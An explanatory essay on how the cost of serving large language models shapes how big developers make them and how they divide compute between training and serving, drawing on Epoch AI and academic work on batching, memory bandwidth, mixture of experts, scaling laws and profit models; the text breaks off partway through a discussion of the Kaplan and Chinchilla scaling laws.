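# How the Cost of Serving Large AI Models Affects Which Models Developers Train and Release

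## What it costs to train a model and what it costs to run it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the program predicts text well. Developers pay to train a model once, but after release they pay to run it on every request, because chips must compute with the parameters to produce each piece of text. Running a finished model for users is called inference, or serving.

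From 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer design that these models use, to the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, nearly every leading language model was larger than the last. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Google's PaLM had 540 billion in 2022. After GPT-4, the models on sale got smaller, as far as outsiders can tell, but kept improving.

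Developers' computing budgets still grew. OpenAI's computing capacity increased about seventeenfold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's chips, spending and training runs. OpenAI's rival Anthropic paid $433 million for computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in the three months from July to September 2026, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

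Developers had far more computing power than before but chose to sell smaller models. The usual explanation is the cost of serving larger ones. If it is right, people who worry about the pace of AI may ask whether serving costs, combined with competition, could slow the largest training runs without a law requiring it.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Whether models have "stopped growing" depends on what one measures, and people who argue about it often measure different things.

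A model's size is its number of parameters. In a dense model, every parameter is used to produce every token. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, about three-quarters of an English word, and developers price use by the token. In a mixture of experts, most of the network is split into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used to produce a given token are called the active parameters. A mixture of experts can have a trillion parameters and use only a few per cent of them for each token, so its size can be given as either its total or its active parameters.

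Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), in a model's final training run. The run begins with pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of text, followed by post-training, which shapes its skills and behaviour, often through reinforcement learning (practice on tasks that a grader scores). As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six operations per active parameter per token of training text. Pre-training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2×10^25 FLOP, as does pre-training one with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The two runs cost about the same, but the smaller model needs only a quarter of the arithmetic each time somebody uses it.

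Developers can make a model cheaper to serve by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data than would minimise training compute for the same performance. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one that they may never sell. In both cases, the size of the released model no longer indicates how much computation went into producing it.

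Research compute is all the compute a developer uses to develop models, including experiments, data generation, failed attempts and the final runs. It can grow while the other two quantities stay the same. Epoch AI notes that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. The lab would not have to combine them into one enormous run.

Worries about the pace of AI are mostly about frontier scaling, the growth in compute used for the largest training runs. That growth continued when released models got smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4–6), and that the largest run then known, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Small released models are therefore weak evidence about how much compute developers use for training, and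 even weaker evidence about how much they use for research.

### A fixed cost and a cost per token

Training is a fixed cost, so a developer that spends $100 million on a training run spends the same amount whether ten people or a billion use the model. Serving cost is what the developer spends to serve each token, mostly on chips, and is distinct from the price it charges. The average cost per token is the training cost divided by the total number of tokens the model ever serves, plus the serving cost per token.

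If serving a model costs $1 per million tokens, the serving bill matches the $100 million training bill after 100 trillion tokens. If serving costs ten times as much, it does so after 10 trillion. For comparison, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a single month, counting both those their tools read and those they wrote, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). In 2025, Erdil wrote in *Inference economics of language models* that the cumulative cost of serving had become comparable to the cost of training and in some cases exceeded it.

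The more a model is used, the more its size adds to the developer's costs. When a developer has few customers, a large training cost is spread over few tokens, and the cost of serving each token is small by comparison. As usage grows, the training cost per token falls towards zero, but the developer still has to pay to serve every token, so serving makes up almost all of the total cost.

The cost of an answer also depends on how many tokens the model generates. A reasoning model, trained to write many intermediate tokens before it answers, may use thousands of tokens on a question that another model answers in a paragraph. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) therefore measures cost per correct answer, which is the cost of one token times the average number of tokens per response, divided by the share of answers that are correct. By this measure, a small model that gives long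 or wrong answers can cost more than a larger, more concise one, even if its cost per token is lower.

### What the chips do to produce a token

Serving has two stages. During prefill, the chips process the user's entire input at once. During decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time, and each new token takes a full pass through the model.

In every pass the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory. The processor itself can hold very little. Erdil works with a cache of about 50 megabytes per chip, while Llama 2 70B, a dense model from Meta, takes up 140 gigabytes at the common precision of two bytes per parameter. The parameters therefore sit in high-bandwidth memory, fast memory stacked beside the processor, and flow through it afresh at every step. Arithmetic adds a second demand, one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each user's token. Since the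 chips can read and calculate at the same time, the slower of the two jobs sets the pace. For a dense model and short inputs, Erdil writes this as:

time per step = the larger of (bytes of parameters ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × users ÷ arithmetic speed)

Serving more users at once takes more arithmetic, but fetching a parameter from memory takes the same time whether the chips apply it to one user's text or a hundred. Providers therefore group many requests into a batch and generate one token for each request per step. As long as memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, doubling the batch size halves the cost per token.

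Larger batches stop lowering the cost per token once the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters from memory. Erdil's formula puts this crossover at a batch of (bytes per parameter × arithmetic speed) ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth). That is about 200 users for a chip that does 2×10^15 operations a second at one byte per parameter and reads 4.8 terabytes (TB) a second. A smaller batch leaves some of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. A larger one makes each user wait longer without making tokens any cheaper, so a provider with more customers does better to start a second copy of the model.

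Long conversations also add to the data the chips must read. To avoid re-reading the whole conversation for each new token, the chips keep a running record of it, known as the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the intermediate results that the model looks up). Each user has a separate cache, so batching does not reduce the amount of cache read per user. Epoch AI calculated the effect for Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The model is open-weight, meaning that Moonshot published its parameters, so any firm can serve it. A conversation of about 8,500 tokens needs a cache of about 265 megabytes, even though K2.6 uses a design that compresses it, and the chips read the whole cache at every step. On one rack of 72 Nvidia chips, the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck falls from 869 users with inputs of 8,000 tokens to 130 users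 with inputs of 25,000.

Longer inputs greatly reduce the number of tokens that chips can produce. Epoch AI estimated the output of the world's stock of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips if all of them served Kimi K2.6. With inputs of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, they could produce 20 billion tokens a second. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, they could produce 500 million, a fortieth as many.

Inputs that long are now common because software agents work through a task in many steps and carry the history along. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that such sessions dominate the traffic of commercial serving. It also explains why the fortyfold penalty is smaller in practice: an agent's next request mostly repeats its previous one, and in the paper's recorded coding sessions the chips could reuse more than 95% of the cache. Reuse avoids the arithmetic of prefill but still takes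 memory, because the cache has to be stored between requests.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that high-bandwidth memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% at the start of 2024. No single hardware design suits every use, because the balance needed between arithmetic, memory bandwidth and memory capacity varies widely from one kind of agent work to another (*Heterogeneous Computing*, 2026).

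### Speed against cost

A provider can also sell speed by spreading one copy of the model over more chips, so that each chip has less to read per step. But the chips must then exchange partial results several times in every layer of the network, which takes longer with more chips. In Erdil's simplified model, one part of the time per step falls in inverse proportion to the number of chips and another grows with its square root, so speed peaks at a certain number of chips and adding more slows the model down. On H100 chips with short inputs, he calculates that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 peaks at 966 tokens a second for each user on 11 chips, and the 70-billion version at 234 on 26 chips. For GPT-4, using an architecture that analysts published in 2023 and OpenAI never confirmed, he gets 56 tokens a second on 173 chips.

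This leads to a rule of thumb that the shortest possible step time grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. Measurements on Google's PaLM models fit it closely, with best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Large models are therefore slow as well as expensive, and customers notice both when an agent takes hundreds of steps.

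In Erdil's simplified model, serving tokens at top speed costs only about three times as much as serving them at the cheapest possible rate. Real providers pay much more for speed, because traffic between chips grows with the batch. To go fast they must shrink the batch, which leaves fewer users to share the cost of reading the parameters. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMAX AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* cites the old adage "fast, big, or cheap — pick two". Because of this tradeoff, the benchmark, which the analysis firm SemiAnalysis makes and has since renamed InferenceX, tests many chips and settings. A cost per token means little unless one also knows how fast the tokens arrived.

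To see how well this kind of theory matches the market, Erdil compared an early version, which assumed chips at $2 an hour, with the fastest services on Nvidia hardware. One provider sold the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 400 tokens a second for 20 cents per million tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter version at about 150 tokens a second for 90 cents. Speeds were within a factor of two of the theoretical limit, and prices were less than twice the cost of renting the chips. The larger model had nearly nine times as many parameters, cost customers four and a half times as much per token, and ran at well under half the speed.

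### A worked example

Two hypothetical models illustrate the mechanism. The first is dense, with 200 GB of active parameters, and runs on a server with eight chips in batches shared by 64 users. Each chip rents for $3 an hour and reads 4.8 TB from memory a second, about the rate of Nvidia's H200. The second model is ten times larger and runs on ten times as many chips.

| | Smaller model | Model ten times larger |
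|---|---|---|
| Parameters to read at each step | 200 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Chips | 8 | 80 |
| Combined memory bandwidth | 38.4 TB/s | 384 TB/s |
| Steps per second, at most | 192 | 192 |
| Tokens per second for 64 users | about 12,300 | about 12,300 |
| Chip rental per hour | $24 | $240 |
| Cost per million tokens | about $0.54 | about $5.40 |

Each user sees the same speed in both cases, but the larger model's tokens cost ten times as much because ten times as many chips are producing them.

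The dollar figures depend heavily on the batch size, and 64 is a conventional choice. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* uses the same batch size, with chips at $2.50 an hour, and calls it a placeholder. It also says that the ratio between two models' costs does not change with the batch size, which is why this example is more useful for comparing models than for pricing them. With only 16 users, the smaller model's tokens cost about $2.17 per million. With around 200 users at one byte per parameter, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the cost reaches its minimum of about 17 cents per million.

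### What the example leaves out

Chips do not reach their advertised speeds. Epoch AI fitted its own, more detailed calculation to 111 test runs from InferenceX and found that real systems got about 65% of the stated arithmetic speed and 30% of the stated memory bandwidth. The 30% figure also accounts for the time chips spend sending results to one another. At 30% of the stated bandwidth, the $0.54 in the example becomes about $1.80.

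Engineers have ways to offset these losses. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so a single reading of the parameters can produce several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the decoding rate at a given batch size and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 once prefill is included. Chunked prefill uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle during decoding to start processing the next users' inputs. These savings roughly cancel the losses, but that is a coincidence and doesn't make the figures in the table accurate to two digits.

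The example also leaves out the users' conversation histories. If each of the 64 users has a history of 128,000 tokens and a cache as compact as Kimi K2.6's, the caches total about 275 gigabytes, more than the parameters. The chips then read well over twice as much per step, which raises the cost to about $1.30 before any other correction.

The tenfold comparison understates the large model's cost because it leaves out the network. Eighty chips do not fit in one eight-chip server, and Erdil puts the speed of the links between servers at 50 gigabytes a second per chip, against 450 inside a server. Exchanges between servers also add a delay, which grows by around 10 microseconds each time the number of servers doubles, compared with 1.2 microseconds for each additional chip inside a server. To match the small model's speed, a provider will have to run the large model in smaller batches and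 pay more than ten times as much per token.

Chip rental is only part of what a company spends to offer a model. The table leaves out the cost of staff, spare capacity for busy hours, and service for people who pay nothing.

### How larger models become affordable to serve

A developer does not have to accept the tenfold penalty, and the industry has spent several years finding ways around it.

Mixture of experts is the most important, though its effect is less direct than it seems. For a single user, the chips read only the active experts. In a batch, different users' tokens go to different experts, so a large batch needs nearly all of them. Erdil gives the expected share of experts that a batch needs as 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b, where b is the number of users and s is the ratio of total to active experts. With one expert in sixteen active and 64 users, the share is 98%. A busy provider therefore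 reads almost the whole model at each step, so the table's "parameters to read" should be the total or close to it.

A sparse model saves on arithmetic, which depends only on its active parameters. As the batch grows, more users split the cost of reading the parameters from memory, while the arithmetic per token stays the same. A sparse model served to enough people at once, which can mean many hundreds, therefore approaches the cost of a dense model with only its active parameters. A provider with few customers can't reach that cost, which gives the largest companies an advantage in serving large sparse models even when the parameters are public.

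Lower numerical precision reduces the amount of data a chip must read from memory. A trillion parameters take two terabytes at 16 bits each and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, so rounding from 16 bits to 4 cuts the reading by three-quarters. Chips also do more operations a second on shorter numbers. Rounding can reduce accuracy, and a developer that has already gone from 16 bits to 4 has few bits left to remove, so developers can make this gain once or twice but not every year.

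Newer hardware can fit a model that used to be split across several servers into a single fast network. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, joins 72 chips in one rack with fast links among all of them. The rack's memory holds 13.4 TB and can be read at 576 TB a second. At 4-bit precision, the rack can read all of Kimi K2.6's parameters in about 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 13 for the eight-chip server in the worked example. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the GB200 also delivered about 1.8 times as much computing performance per dollar as the H100 and H200 at the end of 2025, and its successor, the GB300, delivered about 2.3 times as much.

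Together, these effects can make a larger model cheaper to serve than a smaller one, so total parameter count alone is a poor guide to serving cost. After allowing for real-world losses, Epoch AI estimated that one GB200 rack could produce about 400,000 output tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, with inputs of 8,000 tokens and prefill included. At $3 per chip-hour, this comes to about 15 cents per million tokens, compared with $0.54 for the much smaller dense model in the table. K2.6 would still be cheaper at double the rent. The comparison favors K2.6 because the rack serves a far larger batch and runs at full capacity around the clock, and few providers will get their costs as low as 15 cents. Epoch AI's own conversion, in which $300 buys about 25 million output tokens of K2.6, implies that customers pay around $12 per million. Idle capacity, longer inputs, faster service and profit all account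 for part of the difference.

Li and colleagues at Epoch AI have tried to measure how quickly the world's capacity to serve AI models is growing. The usual measure of a stock of chips is its arithmetic speed, which leaves out the memory and the links between chips that often limit performance. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index that includes them. On 18 November 2026 Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined that index with data on chip sales and estimated that the world's capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Much of the 4.6 comes from additional chips, but the ratio of the two figures implies that the average unit of computing power became about 1.8 times better at this kind of work. A model that was too expensive to offer widely one year may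 therefore be affordable the next, with no change to the model.

Cheaper serving does not necessarily free up chips for larger models, because customers also want more tokens. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, though the levels of both were very uncertain. When chips are scarce, a developer that serves a large model gives up other customers whom the same chips could have served. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculated that the memory manufacturers are likely to ship through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open-weight model. The leading developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that difference is due to size.

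## Theory: how to divide computing power between training and serving

A developer can usually reach a given answer quality by using more computing power for training and less for each answer, or the reverse. The better choice depends on how many answers the developer expects to sell.

In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how far several techniques can stretch this exchange. They counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Converted to multiples, their ranges are:

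| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in serving compute per answer | Effect of larger scale on the range | Where most models stood in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 16× | 5× | none | least training |
| Pruning | about 10× | about 10× | grows slightly | least training |
| Tree search | 40× | 40× | vanishes near perfect performance | mixed |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | grows | least serving |
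| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | 10× | 28× | none | least serving |
| Chain of thought (writing out intermediate steps) | not measured | not measured | unknown | least serving |

The range for overtraining comes from a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that gives a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learns from. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

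error = floor + A ÷ (parameters)^a + B ÷ (training tokens)^b

A developer can cut the number of parameters, which lowers serving compute but raises the second term, and then train on more text until the third term has fallen by as much as the second rose. Once serving compute has been cut roughly fivefold, further cuts require very large increases in training compute, because the third term can't fall below zero. Later researchers included the cost of serving in the law itself.

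Pruning removes parameters after training. In the version that Villalobos and Atkinson studied, the developer trains a network, sets the smallest 20% of its parameters to zero, resets the others to their starting values, and trains again. Each round takes less compute than the last because the network is smaller. Reaching a tenth of the original size takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. The data came from image models, and the researchers suspected that the larger ones were overfitting (memorising their training data), which would make pruning look better than it is.

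Tree search instead adds work at the time of use. A game-playing program looks ahead through possible lines of play before it moves, and a developer can have it examine more of them rather than train it for longer. Among programs that played the board game Hex badly, a little over 40 times more search made up for ten times less training. Close to perfect play, this ratio nearly reversed, so a given increase in search made up for a larger cut in training. At perfect play, neither more search nor more training could improve the program.

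With repeated sampling, the model answers the same question many times and the developer keeps the best attempt. The very large range in the table applies only where a computer can check answers at almost no cost, as it can with formal proofs or code that has to pass tests. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in that range because they extrapolated to twice the range of their data, and because the gains from more attempts levelled off on an easier set of maths problems. Where checking is expensive and only a few candidate answers can go forward, using 28 times more compute for serving replaces about a tenfold increase in training compute.

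These ranges don't simply add up. Overtraining and pruning both reduce the number of parameters, so a developer that has done one gains little from the other. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combining techniques could save two or three orders of magnitude at most, except on tasks where checking answers takes little compute. As a rule of thumb, they estimated that each technique cuts the compute for either training or serving by about a factor of ten and raises the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

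### The cheapest split

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Erdil turned this into a rule for dividing a compute budget. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving, and ten times as much training compute cuts the serving compute needed for the same quality to a tenth. The developer can then use 10 units for each, reducing the total from 101 units to 20.

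The exchange rate need not be one for one. Say that β orders of magnitude of extra training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of serving compute. For small changes, this means that a developer who raises training compute T by β per cent can cut total serving compute S by α per cent. The change saves compute as long as α per cent of S is more than β per cent of T. If it is less, the opposite change saves compute. So at the cheapest split the two amounts are equal:

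β × T = α × S

which makes training's share of the total

T ÷ (T + S) = α ÷ (α + β)

Erdil reached the same result by writing the total as T × 10^(βt) + S × 10^(−αt) and setting its derivative to zero at t = 0. Here t is how far the developer moves along the trade-off between training and serving.

His second example has a budget of 300 units, α = 2 and β = 1, so a tenfold increase in training cuts serving a hundredfold. The rule assigns 200 units to training and 100 to serving. With 150 units each, the developer could raise training by 0.1 orders of magnitude, cut serving by 0.2 orders of magnitude, and get the same quality for about 283 units. The same move from the 200–100 split raises the total to about 315, and the opposite move raises it to about 317.

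A moderate error in the exchange rate wastes little compute. In that example, an even split wastes only about 6% of the compute, even though α is twice β. One side would need ten times as much compute as the other only if α were ten times β or a tenth of it, and nothing in Villalobos and Atkinson's table is close to that. Erdil concluded that training and serving should cost roughly the same, within an order of magnitude.

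He also made a rough check using a figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training on a token takes about three times as much computing power as serving one, because the chips also have to run a backward pass to adjust the parameters. Training on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about as much computing power as serving 30 trillion, which is close to OpenAI's yearly total. The match is suggestive, but usage has grown so much since then that it is evidence only about that time.

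### What rising demand does to training

Erdil's essay does not cover what happens when demand changes, but the answer follows from his assumptions. Write N for the number of answers and x for the compute spent on each, so that S = N × x. Quality stays the same as long as T^α × x^β stays the same. The cheapest split still requires β × T = α × N × x, which makes x proportional to T ÷ N. Putting that into the condition for constant quality gives

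T proportional to N^(β ÷ (α + β))

x proportional to N^(−α ÷ (α + β))

With α = β, tenfold demand raises the best training compute by the square root of ten, about 3.2 times, and cuts the compute per answer by the same factor. A developer that spent 10 units on training and 10 on serving would need 110 units if it kept the same model. With a newly trained model it would need about 63, split evenly. The other exchange rates in the table give different numbers but the same pattern:

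| Exchange rate (training : serving, in orders of magnitude) | Training's share of compute | Training compute after tenfold demand | Compute per answer after tenfold demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining, 1.2 : 0.7 | 37% | 4.3× | 2.3 times less |
| Even exchange, 1 : 1 | 50% | 3.2× | 3.2 times less |
| Repeated sampling, costly checks, 1 : 1.45 | 59% | 2.6× | 3.9 times less |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checks, 3 : 6 | 67% | 2.2× | 4.6 times less |

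Heavier demand therefore favours using less compute for each answer and more for training. When a model answers in a single pass, the compute per answer depends mainly on its active parameters, so heavier demand is a reason to release a smaller model and train it with more compute. Distillation fits this pattern if T includes the training of the larger model.

If a developer's budget is fixed, the cheapest split still gives training the share α ÷ (α + β), so training compute does not change when demand rises. Total serving compute also stays the same but is spread over more answers, so a tenfold rise in demand leaves a tenth of the compute for each answer, and quality falls. If the budget instead grows in proportion to demand, because every customer pays, compute per answer stays constant and a tenfold rise in demand increases training compute tenfold. Training compute grows faster in this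 case than in the other two.

Epoch AI reached an equivalent result in another essay, about the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI. If output is proportional to serving compute times training compute raised to the power c, where c is α ÷ β in the notation above, then doubling both multiplies output by 2^(1+c). With c = 1, twice the compute produces four times the output. The largest developer therefore has a cost advantage that grows with its size, and it needs large training runs to keep that advantage.

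### Where the assumptions give way

The rule assumes that the developer knows how much demand there will be. Suppose it uses 10 units of computing power on training because it expects to use 10 on serving. If demand turns out ten times higher, it uses 110 units in total when 63 would have been enough, or 74% more than necessary. If demand is ten times lower, it uses 11 units when 6.3 would have been enough, which is also 74% more. Low demand is harder to survive, though, because the developer has already paid for training and has only a tenth of the expected sales to cover the bill, whereas high demand brings in ten times the expected sales. A company without large reserves therefore has a reason to train less than the rule recommends. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a similar reason for his company's relatively cautious spending, saying that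 even a slight miscalculation could sink it.

Each technique for using more training to reduce serving compute works only over a limited range, and Erdil thought this was the most likely way for his conclusion to fail. Overtraining can raise training compute 16-fold and cut serving compute fivefold. At a constant exchange rate, the cheapest split reaches the end of that range after demand has risen about 80-fold (16 × 5). That takes a little under two years if demand grows tenfold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated in May 2026. The real exchange rate worsens gradually, so the end would come later and less abruptly. After that, extra training no longer makes answers of the same quality cheaper, so the serving bill grows in proportion to demand and training's share shrinks. Reducing repeated sampling can't help if the model already answers in one attempt. The developer needs another technique,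 such as distillation, or has to put the extra training into better answers instead of cheaper ones.

The third problem is that Erdil counted operations, while chips that serve large models often sit idle while they wait for data from memory. The rule still holds if T and S are measured in dollars, because the derivation only needs a total to minimise, but the best number of operations changes. If memory limits make a serving operation cost three times as much as a training operation, the best training compute rises by a factor of 1.7 when α = β, as it would if demand tripled.

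Falling serving prices have the opposite effect. A developer buys training at the start and serving over the following months or years, when chips are better. Halving the cost of serving has the same effect as halving demand, and lowers the best training compute by a factor of 1.4 when α = β. Epoch AI's figures for serving capacity imply that a unit of computing power could serve about 1.8 times as much after a year. If training had not become similarly more efficient, this would cut the best training compute by about a quarter for the same demand and quality. Tenfold growth in demand over the same year would far outweigh this cut.

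### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Villalobos and Atkinson wrote before reasoning models existed. These models make the exchange easier to observe, because the same model can spend more or fewer tokens on a question. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups public test results by estimated training compute and compares how many tokens each group needed for the same score. To get 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models with about ten times less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, while the models with more training compute needed 111,300. The paper describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two token counts differ about 14-fold, which is closer to 1.2. Either figure is consistent with the 2023 estimates, and Erdil's rule would give a training share of 54–58%.

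The estimate is rough because it counts tokens rather than compute, and because outsiders have to guess the training compute of most commercial models. Models with more training probably use more compute per token, which would narrow the gap. The overall pattern is more informative. In every release period, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any number of tokens. A developer can therefore save on training by letting a model think longer, but only until its scores stop rising.

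The rate varies with the task. OpenAI released its open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one did, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder tests. If so, α and β differ between a routine customer query and a difficult research problem, and no single split is best for a developer that serves both.

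Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into Erdil's rule. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimated that a tenfold increase in serving compute has the same effect as about 3 to 10 times more pre-training. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* found a much worse rate for reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's published results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more serving compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. At that rate, for a model whose pre-training is complete, Erdil's rule would give reinforcement learning a third of the remaining budget and serving two thirds.

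Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, however, comes from teaching a model to make good use of longer answers, so the developer pays more for training and also more for each answer. Under the rule, training and serving are substitutes, but here the costs of both rise. The serving cost grows with every customer, so the developer can't spread it across them.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that point but disputes how long the burden lasts. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. To solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Some of such savings come from distillation or from training models to reason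 more briefly, so developers are again spending money on training to make answers cheaper. The essay also calls Ord's 10,000-fold figure uncertain, because he read it off a few points on a chart whose axis had no numbers and because OpenAI had little reason at the time to make reinforcement learning efficient.

Two studies from 2026 examined how to divide the training budget among stages of training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Starting reinforcement learning early, on a poorly pre-trained model, gained little. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited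 Multistage Training Pipelines*, solved a much simpler mathematical model of single-layer networks, with supervised training between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Pre-training took the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rose with the budget and then fell. Neither study included the cost of serving. If reinforcement learning makes answers longer, and so more expensive to serve, the best share for a developer with many customers is probably lower than either study found.

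Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, account for serving by choosing the size of the model, the amount of training text and the number of attempts per question together. With a fixed serving budget per question, a model half the size gets twice as many attempts, and by their calculations small, heavily overtrained models do best. In one test, a model with 37 million parameters and about 27 attempts per question solved 58% of simple multi-step arithmetic problems. The best model trained by the Chinchilla recipe, with 901 million parameters and one attempt, solved 18%.

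Their score counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes that somebody can recognise the right one with no extra work. All of their models had fewer than a billion parameters. They also set separate limits on training and serving compute, so their result bears on what kind of model to train rather than on how much compute to use in training it. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) uses a single compute budget for both, in a simple mathematical model where training also makes each later attempt more productive. While that effect lasts, the best policy puts more compute into training than a fixed exchange rate between the two would suggest.

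### When the developer also chooses quality

Erdil's rule takes quality and demand as given, but in a market they depend on each other, since a better model attracts more customers and lets the developer charge more. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a company that maximizes profit by choosing the size of its model, the amount of training data and the number of tokens to sell.

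Their model rules out overtraining by assumption. Quality depends only on whichever is scarcer, parameters or data, so extra text for a small model adds nothing. They justify this with a calculation from the Chinchilla law, in which the two are complements with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.76 (zero would mean no substitution). This simplification is convenient, but it removes the trade-off between parameters and data that the rest of this theory depends on. Under their assumptions, a company with more efficient chips trains a larger model on more data and serves that same model.

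Hao and Merrill then compare the growth in training that would maximise profit with the growth that has occurred. They assume that computing power per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year and that training methods become three times more efficient each year. In their default case, where each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price customers will pay, spending on training should grow at most 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI's measured trend is fivefold. Hao and Merrill conclude that training is growing too fast to maximise profit, unless customers value quality more than the default case assumes.

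However, the comparison mixes units, because their limit applies to dollars and the fivefold trend is in operations. Each year a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations as the year before, so the limit in operations is about 5.6-fold, and the trend falls within it. If chips stopped improving, dollars and operations would grow at the same rate, and the limit would be between 3-fold and 4.7-fold, depending on how much customers value quality. Fivefold growth would then be unprofitable, and a profit-maximising company would slow down even without regulation.

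Hao and Merrill model a company with no competitors, and Erdil models a developer that faces a fixed number of requests. Competition could either reduce or increase the compute spent on training. A rival could cut prices until the margin on each token no longer repays a large training run, or it could release a better model, so that other developers must train a larger one or lose customers. Equations for a single firm can't determine which effect is stronger. They also define T as the compute that produced the product on sale, which leaves out the rest of a developer's research compute, and there is no obvious best size for that remainder relative to demand.

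## Experiments: how far a smaller model can replace a larger one

The theory uses a scaling law, a curve that researchers fit to many training runs, to estimate how much overtraining, or extra training text, a small model needs to match a large one. Developers also use such curves to predict how well a much larger model will do before they pay to train it. The curves usually predict the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. These estimates depend on the curve being accurate, and developers have already made several famous models the wrong size by trusting a curve too much.

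### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the first influential scaling law to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Doubling a model's size cut its loss by about 5%. In their fit, the loss from too little training shrank quickly as training went on, while the loss from small size shrank slowly as models grew. Longer training soon brought little improvement, so they advised using most new compute to train larger models. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of text only as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would train a model about 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as much text. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 1.7 training tokens per parameter and Google's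 PaLM about 1.4, both close to what the rule recommends.

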